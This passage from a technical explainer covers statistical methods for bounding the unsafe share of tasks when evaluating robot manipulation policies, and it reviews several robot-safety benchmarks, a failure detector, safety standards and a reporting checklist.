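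Suppose for the moment that testing a task always reveals whether it is unsafe. If a share u of the population is unsafe, the chance that T randomly drawn tasks are all safe is (1 − u)^T. The 95% upper limit is the share at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit on the unsafe share = 1 − 0.05^(1/T)

This is the formula for clean episodes on one task, with tasks in place of episodes.

| Tasks tested, none unsafe | Upper limit on the unsafe share |
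|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A policy can complete ten tasks safely and still be unsafe on a quarter of its jobs. A safety claim needs somewhat fewer tasks when the list of jobs is short. If the engineers draw 47 of the 200 jobs and find none unsafe, they can claim that at most 5% of the list is unsafe. The same claim about a very large population of jobs would require 59.

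A policy that is unsafe on 1% of tasks, well within a 5% limit, has only a 55% chance of passing a test that allows no unsafe tasks out of 59. Testing 93 tasks and allowing one unsafe task supports the same 5% claim and raises the policy's chance of passing to 76%. But the engineers have to choose this plan beforehand. If they start with 59 tasks and add 34 only after one turns out unsafe, the chance of a false claim rises from 5% to about 7.5%. If they repair the policy after a failure, they have to start again with a new sample, because the earlier results came from the old version.

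### What a limited number of episodes adds

An unsafe task can show no violations in testing and so look clean. Suppose the engineers call a task unsafe if its violation rate is above 5.8%, and they run 50 episodes per task. An unsafe task then has less than a 5% chance of looking clean. If a share u of tasks is unsafe, a randomly drawn task looks clean with a probability of at most 1 − 0.95u. The upper bound on the unsafe share is therefore the earlier bound divided by 0.95. With 59 clean tasks it is 5.2% instead of 5%, and the engineers need 62 clean tasks to bring it back to 5%.

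The adjustment is much larger with fewer episodes or a stricter limit. With ten episodes per task, a task just above the 5.8% limit looks clean about 55% of the time, and 59 clean tasks show only that at most 11% are unsafe. If the engineers keep 50 episodes but define unsafe as a rate above 1%, that upper bound is 12.5%.

Even so, it is better to spread a given number of clean episodes over more tasks. The next table shows four ways to divide 2,950 episodes, assuming none contains a violation.

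| Tasks | Episodes per task | Upper limit on the share of tasks with a rate above 5.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 295 | 26% |
| 59 | 50 | 5.2% |
| 295 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 2,950 | 1 | 1.7% |

*RoboLab* has 120 tasks with ten episodes each. If a policy had no violations in those 1,200 episodes, and the tasks were a random sample, the upper limit would be 5.5%. That is nearly as low as the limit from 59 tasks with 50 episodes each, and it takes less than half the episodes.

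### A guarantee that allows for some unsafe tasks

These calculations require a record with no failures. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, prove a theorem that also covers records with poor performance on some tasks, different numbers of episodes per task, and graded scores. They developed it for policies that learn by trial and error, but it works for any fixed policy.

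They define safety as the share of tasks in the population on which the policy's average performance is at least B. For a robot, performance could be the proportion of episodes without a violation, so B = 0.99 would mean a violation rate of at most 1%. The method has five steps:

1. Draw n tasks at random and run the policy for a number of episodes on each.
2. For each task, calculate a lower confidence bound on performance that has at most a small probability β of being too high. If all m episodes on a task are clean, the exact bound is β^(1/m).
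3. Count the tasks whose bound is below B. Call this number k and treat these tasks as unsafe.
4. A few of the other n − k bounds may be wrong. Choose a number K such that at least K of them are almost certainly correct.
5. If so, at most n − K of the n sampled tasks are truly unsafe. Find the unsafe share ε in the population at which so few unsafe tasks would be just improbable enough to rule out.

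The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least a share 1 − ε of the population reaches B, where ε solves

P(at least K of the n − k bounds are correct) − [1 − δ/(n + 1)] = P(at most n − K of n tasks are unsafe if the unsafe share is ε)

The left side is the part of the permitted error that remains after allowing for wrong bounds on individual tasks. On the right side, this remainder covers the random error from sampling tasks. Dividing δ by n + 1 is a Bonferroni correction for the possible values of K, so the engineers can try them all and keep the best result.

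The theorem assumes that the sampled tasks and the next task are drawn independently from the same population, and that episodes on a task are independent. It makes no assumption about how performance varies across the population. The engineers must also fix B and β without looking at the results. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend a β of about δ/n.

They tested the method in four simulated environments. In one, a robot crosses a slippery bridge in a grid world, and each task has its own chance of slipping. Two others use walking bodies whose mass and size vary between tasks. In the fourth, a robot has to visit some zones and avoid others in a given order. The samples ranged from 50 tasks with 100 episodes each to 200 tasks with 1,000, and δ was 0.01. To check the guarantees, they estimated the true shares from ten million episodes per environment. The guaranteed share never exceeded the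 estimated true share and was close to it, especially where nearly all tasks reached B. However, none of the environments involved manipulation, and a computer could generate new random tasks at will.

If a robot arm's policy has no violations in 1,000 episodes on each of 200 tasks, then with the paper's settings the theorem guarantees that at least 93% of tasks have a violation rate of at most 0.9%. If five of the 200 tasks fall short of B, the guarantee drops to about 88% of tasks. Running these 200,000 episodes at one minute each would take 139 days without a break. With 100 episodes on each of 50 tasks, again without a violation, the theorem guarantees only that 80% of tasks have a rate of at most 8.8%.

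When an evaluation finds no unsafe tasks, the simpler calculation gives a stronger guarantee than the theorem. At the same 99% confidence, it raises the guaranteed share of safe tasks from 93% to 97.7% in the first case and from 80% to 91% in the second. Engineers who plan to accept a policy only if the evaluation finds no unsafe tasks should use this calculation, and keep the theorem for plans that tolerate a few.

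Schnitzer and colleagues also discuss a guarantee about a single episode on a new task. Engineers can use only one episode per task for this guarantee, because repeated episodes on the same task are not independent draws. If 299 random tasks each have one clean episode, the chance of a violation in one episode on a new task is at most 1%. This guarantee suits a job that the robot does once and where one failure is unacceptable. If the robot will do the same job for months, a guarantee about the task's long-run violation rate is more useful.

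### Dividing a budget between tasks and episodes

A new task costs more than another episode, because someone has to find the objects, build the scene and write the success and safety rules. For an average effect, whose variance has a between-task term and an episode term, there is a standard rule from survey sampling for the best number of episodes per task:

episodes per task = √[(cost of a new task / cost of an episode) × (episode variance / between-task variance)]

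The rule comes from multiplying the variance by the total cost and finding the number of episodes that makes the product smallest.

In the safety-filter example, the episode variance is about 2,600 per pair of episodes and the between-task variance is about 81, a ratio of about 32. Suppose a new task takes an hour to set up and a pair of episodes takes two minutes to run, a ratio of 30. The engineers should then run √(30 × 32), or about 31, pairs per task. At that rate, they can test 20 tasks in 41 hours.

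| Tasks | Pairs of episodes per task | Standard error of the average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 377 | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 92 | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 31 | 2.9 points |
| 30 | 11 | 3.3 points |

All four plans take about 41 hours. Anything from 10 to 30 tasks works reasonably well, and this leeway helps because evaluators can only guess the between-task variance before the experiment.

The best number of tasks depends on how much work it takes to add one. If the tasks already exist in a simulator, adding one takes almost no work, and the best plan is to run one episode on each of as many tasks as possible. *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that control robots, runs one episode per model and task. But a single episode can't show whether the robot always fails a task or failed it once by bad luck, and *RobotWorld* states that its results don't describe variability over repeated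 trials.

The square-root rule minimises the error of an average, so it doesn't directly show how to limit the share of unsafe tasks. But with the same time requirements, adding tasks is more efficient for that purpose too. To show that at most 5% of tasks have a violation rate above 5.8%, the engineers could run 50 episodes without a violation on each of 62 tasks, which takes about 114 hours at one minute per episode. Running 30 on each of 71 tasks supports the same claim in about 107 hours.

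Engineers can also give some tasks more episodes than others. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of AI models that operate robots, has 42 tasks. It runs the 23 whose scores varied most in eight earlier rounds on four layouts each, and the other 19 on one. The total score varies less with these 111 episodes than with 126 spread evenly. This works well for measuring average performance, but it can hide a rare hazard. A task with a 5% violation rate has a 66% chance of showing no violations in eight episodes. In that case it would look stable, and the plan would give it only one episode.

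### Choosing the next test from the results so far

A fixed plan ignores what the engineers learn along the way. If a policy picks up an apple every time, one more attempt with an orange will probably teach them little. Active testing uses the results so far to choose the next test. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, developed a version for laboratories that compare several policies on many tasks:

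1. Pick one task at random and run every policy on it three times.
2. Train a small neural network to predict the outcomes for every combination of policy and task. It receives the task's written instruction, so it can apply what it learned from one task to a similar one.
3. For each combination, make ten predictions with random parts of the network switched off. If the predictions are individually confident but disagree with one another, a real test would be informative.
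4. Divide this measure of information by a factor that grows with the cost of switching from the current task.
5. Run the combination with the highest score three times, or, in one round out of ten, a random combination. Then retrain the network and return to step 3.

The researchers tried active testing on results that others had already collected, including 81 real-robot tasks with five policies, and on a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks and ten policies. For the same testing effort, it usually estimated average performance better than random testing did. Its advantage in predicting the full range of outcomes was small and inconsistent. The instructions helped the network relate tasks, but at first the nouns had too much influence. The researchers had to give the verbs extra weight so that two tasks wouldn't be treated as alike merely because they involved the same object.

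Evaluators can also use the same idea to choose conditions within a task. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested a VLA model on three tasks with a real arm, varying the object's position, the table height and the camera viewpoint. They ran all 2,331 feasible combinations once, then replayed the results to compare how quickly active and random testing would have learned the overall pattern. With a budget of 100 trials, active testing typically matched the best accuracy of random testing 20 to 40 trials sooner.

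Liao and colleagues treated the policy's own randomness as negligible because the policy behaved consistently when they repeated a condition. Other policies may be less consistent. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, π0.5, a later model in the same series, often succeeded in some trials and failed in others from the same starting scene, so a single trial from a scene is weak evidence of the success rate there.

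Actively chosen tasks are not a random sample, which is the main problem with using them to support a safety claim. If the method avoids tasks that are predicted to go well or that take a lot of work to set up, the formula for clean tasks no longer applies. The method also relies on similar tasks having similar results, but a hazard can make their results differ. The instructions for putting a cup on a shelf and putting a full cup on a shelf are nearly the same, but only the full cup can spill. Anwar and colleagues cover a fixed list of tasks and say that finding the worst ones would need a different selection strategy. A team could reasonably use active testing to search for violations, since a confirmed violation counts however it was found, and keep a separate random sample for the upper limit.

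### Why similar tasks count for less

Forty tasks may contain much less information than the number suggests. Suppose they form four groups of ten, such as ten ways of stacking blocks and ten ways of opening drawers. If the filter works well on one stacking task, it will probably work well on the others, so the tenth stacking task adds little. With N tasks in equal groups of size g, the effective number of tasks for estimating an average is

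effective number = N / [1 + (g − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the within-group correlation, the share of the variation between tasks that comes from differences between the groups. It is 0 if tasks in the same group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are interchangeable. With a correlation of 0.3, 40 tasks in groups of ten are equivalent to 40/3.7, or about 11, unrelated tasks. The same 40 tasks in pairs would be equivalent to about 31.

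Adding more tasks to the same four groups hardly helps. Even with a thousand tasks in each group, the effective number of tasks can't exceed 4/0.3, or about 13. Adding a fifth group of ten tasks would bring it to 13.5.

Grouping also raises the upper limit on the unsafe share. Forty unrelated clean tasks give a limit of 7%, while eleven, the effective number for the grouped tasks, give 24%. The 24% is only a rough guide, because the effective number describes the precision of an average and the true limit depends on how unsafe tasks cluster. If entire groups tend to be safe or unsafe together, four groups are too few to support a safety claim.

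Jobs that a robot performs in one continuous run have the same problem. *HolidayFactory 1.0* warns that the usual statistical corrections for this kind of dependence can be unreliable when there are few runs. Adding more jobs to each run can't make up for having too few runs.

### When more tasks stop helping

Sometimes even unrelated tasks add little, because the main uncertainty comes from something other than the tasks. The most detailed evidence comes from software agents, AI models that carry out jobs such as fixing code or using websites. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks for such agents. Its main data set has 29,923 attempts by 54 models on nine benchmarks. Each model runs inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and carries out its actions, such as editing a file. Most of the nine benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds,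 and none had results from more than three.

The study measures reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation in the models' scores that would persist with new tasks and new scaffolds. For one benchmark with n_i tasks and n_a scaffolds, the formula is

reliability = M / [M + I/n_i + A/n_a + E/(n_i × n_a)]

M is the variance of the lasting differences between models. I is the variance from some models doing better on particular tasks, and A is the variance from some doing better with particular scaffolds. E is the remaining noise. Adding tasks reduces the terms with I and E but not A/n_a, so reliability can't rise above M / (M + A/n_a).

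These benchmarks were already close to that ceiling. Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 web tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. The study's other estimates imply that these two figures are for a single scaffold. By the same formula, testing with ten scaffolds would raise the ceiling there to about 0.64. These estimates are uncertain because two or three scaffolds are a very small sample for judging how much scaffolds matter.

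More tasks are also unnecessary if the claim is narrow. Reliability was between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models alone, but it was already between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, because the scaffold is then part of the product being ranked.

Adding benchmarks helped more than adding tasks. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of using just one raises the projected reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144. This projection assumes that the benchmarks are about equally informative and that adding one has no set-up cost, which would rarely be true of physical robots.

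Most of these figures concern rankings, but a safety claim is about an absolute rate. A scaffold that lowers every model's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

The study has no data on robots, but the formula applies to anything that an evaluation holds fixed. A robotics team usually tests one trained policy on one robot arm in one laboratory. Jang and colleagues' recipe for holding still produced enormously different results from one training run to another, and testing one of the trained policies on a thousand more tasks would not have revealed that.

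## Which tasks a safety claim needs

If engineers draw 59 tasks at random from a long list and find all of them safe, they can claim that at most 5% of the list is unsafe. The calculation also gives 5% if they picked the 59 because the objects were already in the lab, but then they can't reliably apply that figure to the rest of the list.

### Why a count is not enough

People who build benchmarks usually need tasks that a simulator can handle and a program can score. These requirements are unrelated to danger, but they tend to exclude dangerous tasks because hot liquids, people and pets are harder to simulate than bowls and boxes.

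The scenes in *SafeVLA-Bench* contain no people, and its safety rules don't cover burns or actual spills. A policy could pass all 58 of its tasks, and another 58 of the same kind, and still pour boiling water over someone's hand.

Random sampling only partly solves the problem. Suppose a manufacturer lists 200 household jobs, four of which involve hot liquid. A random sample of 59 jobs will miss all four about 24% of the time. If nobody thought to list jobs involving hot liquid, no sample will include them.

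### Three ways to choose tasks

To estimate how often customers will run into trouble, engineers should sample jobs in proportion to how often they expect customers to request them. The safety claim is then about the share of requests for which the policy is unsafe, so rare jobs count for little. If taking a pan off the stove makes up 1% of requests, a sample of 59 requests has about a 55% chance of including no pans. Even if the policy were unsafe with every pan, the claim that "at most 5% of requests are unsafe" could still be true.

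Engineers can protect against this by sorting the tasks by what could go wrong, such as burns, cuts or spills, and drawing a random sample from each hazard class. With five classes and ten clean tasks in each, they can claim that no class has more than 26% unsafe tasks. They don't need a correction for testing five classes, because every class has to pass. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 clean tasks per class, or 295 in total.

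A sample like this can be poor evidence about overall use. If one class makes up 96% of requests and the other four 1% each, the 50 clean tasks only show that at most about 25% of requests are unsafe, because just ten of those tasks come from the class that makes up nearly all requests.

How to sort tasks into classes is a matter of judgement. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of manipulation research, distinguishes four kinds of safety. Physical safety concerns harm to people and things, and procedural safety concerns doing steps in the right order. Operational safety concerns the robot stopping when it should, and semantic safety concerns dangerous or misunderstood instructions. A team that sorted tasks only by physical harm might never test the robot with an instruction it should refuse.

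The third method is to search for failures by testing the tasks that seem most likely to go wrong, such as one with a full cup near the edge of a table. One confirmed violation refutes the claim that the policy is always safe, but the share of these tasks that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in normal use.

Finding no faults in a policy is good evidence of safety only if the testers would probably have found any that existed. Engineers can check how well the testers find faults by giving them a policy with known faults planted in it. If the testers find all 20 planted faults, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share they miss is 14%. That limit applies only to faults like the planted ones.

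| How engineers choose the tasks | What the results can support |
|---|---|
| At random, in proportion to expected use | An upper limit on the share of requests for which the policy is unsafe |
| At random within each hazard class | An upper limit on the unsafe share in every class |
| By searching for failures | A violation can occur on this task |

A team can use all three methods on one policy but should report the results separately.

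### How three safety benchmarks chose their tasks

*SafeVLA-Bench* adds safety rules to existing tasks, 40 from LIBERO and 18 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa-365. A program checks the recording of each episode against up to eight rules. For example, no contact may exceed 200 newtons, no bystander object may move more than 5 mm, and a carried object may not tilt more than 15 degrees. The program skips rules that a task requires the robot to break, such as the tilt rule when the robot has to put a bottle in a wine rack. The evaluation covers 24 policies, with 20 episodes per task on LIBERO and 50 on RoboCasa-365.

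These tasks represent what robotics researchers already test. LIBERO's designers wanted to study how robots transfer knowledge from one task to another, so they had no reason to include hazards in realistic proportions.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, instead built 97 simulated tasks around hazards and grouped them by when the danger arises:

- In 27 tasks, it exists before the robot moves anything. For example, the robot has to move a coffee can that has a bottle standing on it.
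- In 40 tasks, it arises during the movement, such as when the robot carries a dumbbell past a pair of glasses.
- In 30 tasks, it remains afterwards, such as a bottle left too close to the edge of a shelf.

Every task has at least one safe solution and at least one direct but unsafe one. Luo and colleagues ran four policies for 30 episodes on each task, and repeated this with three versions of the instructions.

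In these tasks, the obvious way to do the job is dangerous. With the ordinary instructions, the policies broke the safety rule in 69.7% of episodes, but this isn't an estimate for a home, because nobody knows how common such situations are there. The overall rate would be about 3.5% if one household job in 20 had a hazard of this kind and the rest were harmless, and about 35% if half the jobs had one.

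For *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 66 scenarios by hand from RoboTwin's objects and tasks. They added a hazard such as a hot pan, tightened a limit such as the maximum force, or required steps in a certain order. The scenarios form five suites: force, heat and electricity, distance to obstacles and edges, distance between the robot's two arms, and order of steps. Each policy ran 50 episodes per scenario and setting.

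These scenarios represent the hazards the designers listed, as far as RoboTwin's objects allow. Each suite has about 13 on average. Even if those 13 were a random sample and all were safe, up to 21% of the tasks in that class could be unsafe.

Lyu and colleagues also varied the layout, the wording of the instruction and the camera images. Changes to the layout and images reduced safety much more than ordinary rewording did. But they ran these tests on only ten of the 66 scenarios, about two per suite, so the finding is less general than a result from all 66 would be.

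None of the three teams drew tasks at random from a stated population of jobs, so each violation rate applies only to the tasks in that team's benchmark.

### How violations depend on the kind of task

The rates vary widely even within *SafeVLA-Bench*. The table shows the percentage of episodes with at least one violation for π0.5 and the average for all policies tested on the same tasks.

| Tasks | π0.5, success | π0.5, episodes with a violation | All policies, episodes with a violation |
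|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 100% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 24.5% | 15.5% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 99.0% | 32.5% | 31.7% |
| LIBERO-10 (longer tasks) | 88.5% | 30.5% | 32.5% |
| RoboCasa-365 | 42.3% | 48.8% | 50.9% |

A team that tested π0.5 only on LIBERO-Object would have reported perfect success and almost no violations. On LIBERO-Goal, where the policy succeeded almost as often, the violation rate was 16 times as high.

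The type of violation also changes with the tasks. On LIBERO-Spatial, π0.5 pushed a bystander object too far in 23.5% of episodes and exceeded the force limit in 1%. On LIBERO-Goal, it pushed a bystander object too far in 9.5% and exceeded the force limit in 23.5%. A safeguard that only kept the arm away from neighbouring objects could therefore look very effective on LIBERO-Spatial and much less so on LIBERO-Goal.

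On 26 of the 58 tasks, every policy broke a rule in some of its successful episodes. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode of every policy contained a violation. This could mean that the task can't be done within the rules, or that no policy has learned how. Only one task was free of violations for every policy.

A policy with no violations on one of the other tasks may have been lucky. If 18 policies each had a 10% chance of breaking a rule in each successful episode, and each had 20 successful episodes, the chance that at least one policy showed no violations would be about 90%.

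These rates also depend on where the researchers set the limits. With a force limit of 100 newtons instead of 200, the share of kitchen episodes without a violation falls from 49% to 26%. At 500 newtons it rises to 77%.

In *SafeStage*, the policies completed the task in 33.7% of episodes. They broke the safety rule in about 71% of those successful episodes, or 23.9% of all episodes. The next table breaks these results down by when the hazard arises.

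| When the hazard arises | Episodes with a violation | Successful episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the movement | 91.8% | 87% |
| During the movement | 67.9% | 51% |
| After the movement | 52.1% | 84% |

Hazards after the movement have the lowest violation rate across all episodes, but nearly the highest among successful ones. This is probably because many robots never placed the object, so they couldn't leave it somewhere dangerous. The overall rate could rise as the policies get better at completing tasks.

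Luo and colleagues also tested a simple safety measure, describing the hazard in the instruction. For the coffee can, they told the robot that a bottle stood on it and had to be moved first. On tasks where the hazard remains afterwards, these warnings lowered the violation rate from 52.1% to 45.7%. On tasks where it arises during the movement, they raised the rate from 67.9% to 77.9%. A team that tested only one group of tasks would have concluded that warnings help or that they do harm, depending on the group.

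The violation rate alone would also have been misleading. With the warnings, the share of episodes completed safely fell from 9.8% to 5.9% over all tasks. It fell even on the tasks with fewer violations, from 5.6% to 4.3%, because the robots completed fewer tasks.

In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, heat and electricity were the hardest hazards. OpenVLA-OFT, the strongest of the four policies with full results, safely completed 35% of episodes with these hazards, compared with 47% of episodes where the hazard was a wrong order of steps. ACT, the weakest, safely completed 12% and 27%, respectively.

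Hazard classes with similar descriptions can contain very different tasks. The order of steps was the easiest class here, although *SafeStage*'s hardest tasks also require the right order. The difference may be that opening something before putting an object in it is a normal part of the job, whereas the ordinary instruction in *SafeStage* doesn't mention the bottle on the can.

The benchmarks even differ on whether more capable policies are safer. Lyu and colleagues conclude that they generally are, and in their tests OpenVLA-OFT had a violation in 21% of episodes and ACT in 49%. But for one group of five policies that *SafeVLA-Bench* tested on the same kitchen episodes, success ranged from 43% to 82% while the violation rate stayed between 48% and 51%. The two studies used different policies and safety rules as well as different tasks, so the tasks alone may not explain the difference,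 but neither result can be safely generalized.

### Testing detectors and safeguards on new tasks

A trained safeguard needs two sets of tasks, one for building it and one for testing it. If engineers use the same tasks for both, they learn only whether it works on tasks it was trained for.

*SafeVLA-Bench* used its safety labels to retrain π0.5. It trained the policy on 607 pairs of successful LIBERO-Spatial episodes, one safe and one unsafe in each pair, to prefer the safe one. The share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average over three training runs. The test episodes had new starting states but came from the same suite. The result is good evidence that the retraining makes the policy safer on tasks like those in LIBERO-Spatial, but it doesn't show whether the retrained policy would also use less force on LIBERO-Goal.

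*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that its developers tested on new tasks. It predicts whether a VLA model is about to fail at its task, so that the robot can stop or ask for help. It doesn't detect safety violations, but a violation detector would need the same kind of test. It works as follows:

1. The researchers run the policy on several tasks and label each episode as a success or a failure.
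2. A small neural network reads the policy's internal signals, the numbers it computes just before it chooses a motion, and learns to give failing episodes a high score.
3. The researchers set an alarm threshold from successful episodes, so that only a chosen share of successes would trigger a false alarm.

The detector's training excluded three of ten tasks on LIBERO-10, one of four for each of two robots on the SimplerEnv benchmark, and three of 13 on a real arm. The simulated tests were repeated with three random splits of the tasks.

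The table compares one version of *SAFE* with two simpler detectors that measure how close the internal signals are to those from earlier successes and failures. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode gets a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen successful one, so a detector that guessed at random would score 50%.

| Detector | All simulated tests, seen tasks | All simulated tests, unseen tasks | SimplerEnv, seen tasks | SimplerEnv, unseen tasks |
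|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* (MLP version) | 81.4% | 78.0% | 89.5% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 81.3% | 73.9% | 90.2% | 71.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3% | 67.5% | 88.4% | 52.8% |

The three detectors are almost equally good on the seen tasks, but the one based on Mahalanobis distance is hardly better than chance on the unseen tasks in SimplerEnv. A team that tested only on seen tasks could not have noticed this.

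The unseen tasks were new to the detector but not always to the policy, since the VLA models tested on LIBERO had also been trained on it. They also came from the same benchmarks as the seen tasks, so a new kitchen with new tasks would be a harder test. Each SimplerEnv split had only one unseen task per robot, so the results there could change considerably with other tasks.

The alarm threshold's guarantee on false alarms also holds only if new episodes are statistically like those used to set the threshold. Those episodes came from seen tasks, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on a new task. The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, which usually matter more for safety.

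Engineers testing a safeguard should keep whole hazard classes out of its training, as well as individual tasks. A filter trained on some spills and tested on others may prevent spills well but be useless against burns.

### Why safety may be harder to transfer than skill

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safety on new tasks is inherently harder to learn than the ability to complete them. They reason that a small change in the task can require a large change in the safe way to do it. For example, if a cup's destination moves by a few centimetres, the straight path to it shifts about as much, but the safe path may now go around the other side of a vase.

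They prove a version of this for a simple mathematical system whose state x changes at each step according to

next x = Ax + Bu + Dw

Here u is the action, w is a disturbance, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. A task is a matrix Q that sets the penalty for each kind of deviation from the target state, and a fixed matrix R sets the penalty for effort. Each task has a best controller, a matrix K(Q) that turns the state into an action. The ordinary controller gives the best average result under random disturbances, while the safe one gives the best result under the worst disturbance of limited total size.

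The proof compares the Lipschitz constants of the two controllers. This constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in the controller and the change in the task that causes it. When it is large, knowing the right controller for one task says little about the right one for a similar task. Under certain conditions,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_ordinary)

The bars denote the size of a matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well A, B and R are aligned. If B and R are identity matrices and A is 0.05 times the identity, α is 1 and the safe controller is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task. If A is 0.25 times the identity, the lower bound falls to 0.67 times, so the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder. The proof also requires a system that settles quickly by itself, which in this example means A must be less than about 0.26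 times the identity. In simulations, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive, even when the theorem's conditions didn't hold.

Slutzky and colleagues then trained programs to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The table shows how far each program's actions were from its teacher's. The units differ between settings, so only rows within the same setting can be compared.

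| Setting | Teacher | Error, seen tasks | Error, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear system | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 145 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 25 |
| Language model using customer-management software | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
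| Language model using customer-management software | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The programs imitated both safe teachers and teachers that ignored safety fairly well on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, the quadcopter's error was about six to eight times as large with a safe teacher as with the other kind.

None of the experiments used a robot arm, and the error measures how much a program differs from a safe teacher, not how many violations it commits. A program can differ without causing harm, or differ only slightly and crash. The study also covers only imitation learning, though engineers train most manipulation policies that way. The study is a good reason not to treat success on new tasks as evidence of safety on them, but only safety tests on those tasks can show how large the problem is for a robot arm.

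### What standards and law require

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts. Part 1 covers hazards from the robot itself during intended use and during misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers hazards that come from a particular application, such as welding or laser cutting, and applies the same principle to the integrator, the company that sets up the robot for a job. An arm that meets Part 1 can therefore still be dangerous in some applications.

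Both parts of ISO 10218 exclude household products and service robots that the public can access, so neither part covers a household robot. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the new edition of Part 1 specifies how to measure the maximum force of one class of robots. This tests the arm and can't show when a learned policy will use that force.

Other rules take a similar approach. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise even when nothing is broken, and developers who follow it also look for hazardous situations that nobody has identified yet. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. None of these appears to specify how many tasks a robot policy must pass.

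They are still useful for choosing tasks because they make someone responsible for writing down what the robot is for and how people might misuse it. That list can serve as the task population, with foreseeable misuse as a separate hazard class. It would include instructions like those in Grover's experiment, such as putting vitamins in the children's snack bowl, which a benchmark of ordinary chores would leave out.

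### A reporting checklist

A reader can judge how broadly a safety claim applies if the report includes the six items below. The examples describe a hypothetical test of the collision filter.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task population | The full set of tasks that the claim covers, and any hazards it leaves out | The manufacturer's list of 200 household jobs, none of which involves hot liquid |
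| Selection rule | How the team chose the tested tasks, and when | A computer drew 20 jobs at random before the first test |
| All tasks tried | Every task the team ran, including pilot tests, abandoned tasks and tasks used to build or tune the safeguard | The 20 jobs, plus the bowl, drawer and cup tasks used to tune the filter and left out of the analysis |
| Per-task results | Episodes, violations and successes on each task, with and without the safeguard | A table with 20 rows and the outcome of every episode in a public file |
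| Family of tests | Which tests could have led to the claim, and how the team corrected for them | One test of the average benefit, with no correction, and no significance claims for single jobs |
| Exact claim | One sentence that names the effect, the population and the level of confidence | "Averaged over the 200 listed jobs, the filter lowers the collision rate by 4 to 16 percentage points (95% interval)" |
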